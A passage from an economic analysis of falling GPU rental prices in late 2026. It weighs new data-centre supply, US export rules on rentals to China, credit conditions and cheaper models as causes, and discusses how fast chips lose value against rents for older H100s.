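At 95 per cent utilisation, the wait is 19 times as long as the service time. If the wait shortens by 26 per cent, the formula gives a utilisation of about 93 per cent. A small change in how busy the servers are can therefore cause a large change in waiting, and the 26 per cent figure is only as reliable as Swerve's conversion between the two.

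Even if the conversion is right, utilisation may have fallen because Anthropic added servers. If its capacity had doubled since the winter, a 26 per cent fall in utilisation would mean the workload had grown by 48 per cent. Anthropic's computing bill has been growing fourfold a year, so a doubling in that time is quite possible. Most companies using Claude told Futurum in November that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work, which would be unlikely if large numbers of servers were idle.

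Jefferies also cited talks in July, in which Meta offered to rent up to $10 billion of computing capacity to Anthropic over two years, as a sign that Meta needed outside customers. The talks are equally a sign that Anthropic was looking for more capacity.

### What caused the fall

#### New capacity

SemiAnalysis blames lower rents on new supply. It points to more than 600 megawatts that Nvidia and its partners are bringing online, mostly for leases of one to three years, and to 3,000 megawatts that SpaceX is building, some of it for short-term rental. Much of this capacity will open in 2027, but it can lower rents earlier because a customer who can already book 20,000 GB300s for February has little reason to sign an expensive lease in November.

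The pattern across chips supports this explanation. B300 rents fell most, while H100 rents show no comparable fall. The H100 transaction index stood at $2.74 in mid-October, and the implied price was $2.95 in late November. If customers needed less computing overall, rents for older chips should have fallen first, because owners would move the remaining work to the chips that do it most cheaply.

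EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Musk's claim that rents are falling for groups of about 5,000 processors or fewer but rising for large, tightly connected clusters. Musk has chips to rent out, so he is not a neutral source. He has also asked to rent other companies' GB300s to run Grok, so that SpaceX can use one of its own data centres entirely for training. If he rents them at market prices, that will be better evidence of demand than his comments.

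#### Export rules

SemiAnalysis estimates that the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies has left about 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity in need of new tenants. At 2 kilowatts per processor, that is about 150,000 processors, three times as many as in Anthropic's H200 cluster. Nvidia had already restricted these rentals by 9 November, when *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company's overseas cloud partners faced a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese customers.

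These restrictions probably deepened the fall, but they are unlikely to have started it, because B300 rents peaked in mid-October and the rule took effect on 19 November. The restrictions also did not reduce Chinese companies' demand for computing. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s rose sharply to $2.8 million. Rents can therefore fall in the United States while world demand for computing stays the same.

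#### Credit

Tighter credit can raise or lower rents. The financial website ZeroHedge suggested that lenders had begun to lend less against chips, which raised rents by forcing companies to rent chips they would otherwise have bought. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 lists more expensive financing among the reasons that AI companies wanted fewer chips. Both effects can occur even at the same start-up, which may give up on buying servers and later on renting them too.

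Credit also affects how much of the demand is secure. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a group of buildings in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, using its own credit to support demand for its products.

#### Cheaper models

Cheaper models are the least convincing explanation for the timing of the surplus. Average token prices had been falling since May, but rents on the newest chips kept rising until October or November. If cheaper models were the main cause, the surplus should have appeared in the summer, unless other shortages hid it.

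The split that Musk describes means cheap models could have had some effect on rents. Inference can run on small clusters, so weaker demand for it would show up there first, and rents did fall there. But new short-term capacity also competes in the small-cluster market. SemiAnalysis says more deals went through as prices fell, which points more to extra supply than to weaker demand. On the present evidence, new capacity explains most of the fall, export rules explain some of it, and the contribution of cheap models is too uncertain to estimate.

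### Data that could separate the causes

The most useful figure would be the total number of GPU-hours sold each month, by chip type and lease length. If B300 rents fell 20 per cent and customers rented 30 per cent more hours, new supply would be the likely cause. If customers instead rented 10 per cent fewer hours, demand would have weakened, though only separate figures for Chinese renters would show whether the export rule was responsible.

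Researchers would also need to know how many tokens each model produced and how many processors it used to identify the effect of cheap models. If a host served three times as many tokens on 20 per cent fewer processors, efficiency would have cut its need for computing. Token counts alone, such as the 35-fold rise Kress cited in OpenRouter's weekly tokens over a year, can't show whether this happened.

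Electricity readings would help measure utilisation, because a busy processor draws much more power than an idle one. If a site is fully rented but draws far less power than it did a few months earlier, some of its machines are probably idle. If most of the spare capacity for sale is in newly opened buildings, owners have built ahead of demand, whereas if labs and start-ups are subletting capacity they had planned to use, demand has fallen short of their plans.

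### How fast chips lose value

Rents on old chips are relevant to a dispute about depreciation, the share of a chip's cost that cloud companies deduct from their profits each year. Spreading the cost of a $45,000 processor over six years instead of three lowers the deduction from $15,000 a year to $7,500, so assuming a longer life makes current profits look higher.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American housing before 2008, argues that the big technology companies overestimate how long their chips will remain useful. He estimates that this understates their costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. His fund disclosed a bet against Nvidia in 2025, so he stands to gain if others agree. When The Information reported that chip rents were falling, he said the decline had only begun.

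Rents for older Nvidia chips rose in 2026. Silicon Data's index put the H100, which first shipped in 2022, at about $3.11 an hour in November, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. Mike Intrator, chief executive of the neocloud CoreWeave, said its prices for H100-generation chips and the even older A100 generation had risen 30 to 50 per cent in a quarter. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA's Older GPUs Still Earn Rent* notes that Nvidia uses such rents to argue that its chips do not quickly become obsolete.

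After four years of its six-year life, the $45,000 processor is still worth $15,000 in the owner's accounts. If it is rented 80 per cent of the time at $3.11 an hour and costs 41 cents per rented hour to run, it earns about $18,900 a year after running costs, which covers that value in less than ten months. Ignoring interest, the owner needs a rent of only about $1.48 an hour, at the same utilisation, to cover running costs and recover the $15,000 over the remaining two years.

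But a high rent during a shortage doesn't prove that a chip will last six years. The H100 rented for less in November than when Silicon Data's index began in September 2024, so its recent rise followed a larger fall. Intrator's better evidence is that CoreWeave's multi-year contracts run longer than the period over which it depreciates the chips. Those contracts fix CoreWeave's income in advance, as long as its customers can pay.

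Rents for old chips will be tested when new ones are easy to rent. Suppose a B300 does 3.5 times as much work as an H100. A customer who can get either won't pay more for the H100 than the B300's rent divided by 3.5. With the B300 at $10.85, that limit is $3.10. If new supply brought the B300 down to $5, the limit would fall to $1.43, and the owner of the four-year-old H100 could no longer recover its book value. The B300's owner would still earn more than twice the break-even rent of $2.14 in the earlier example.
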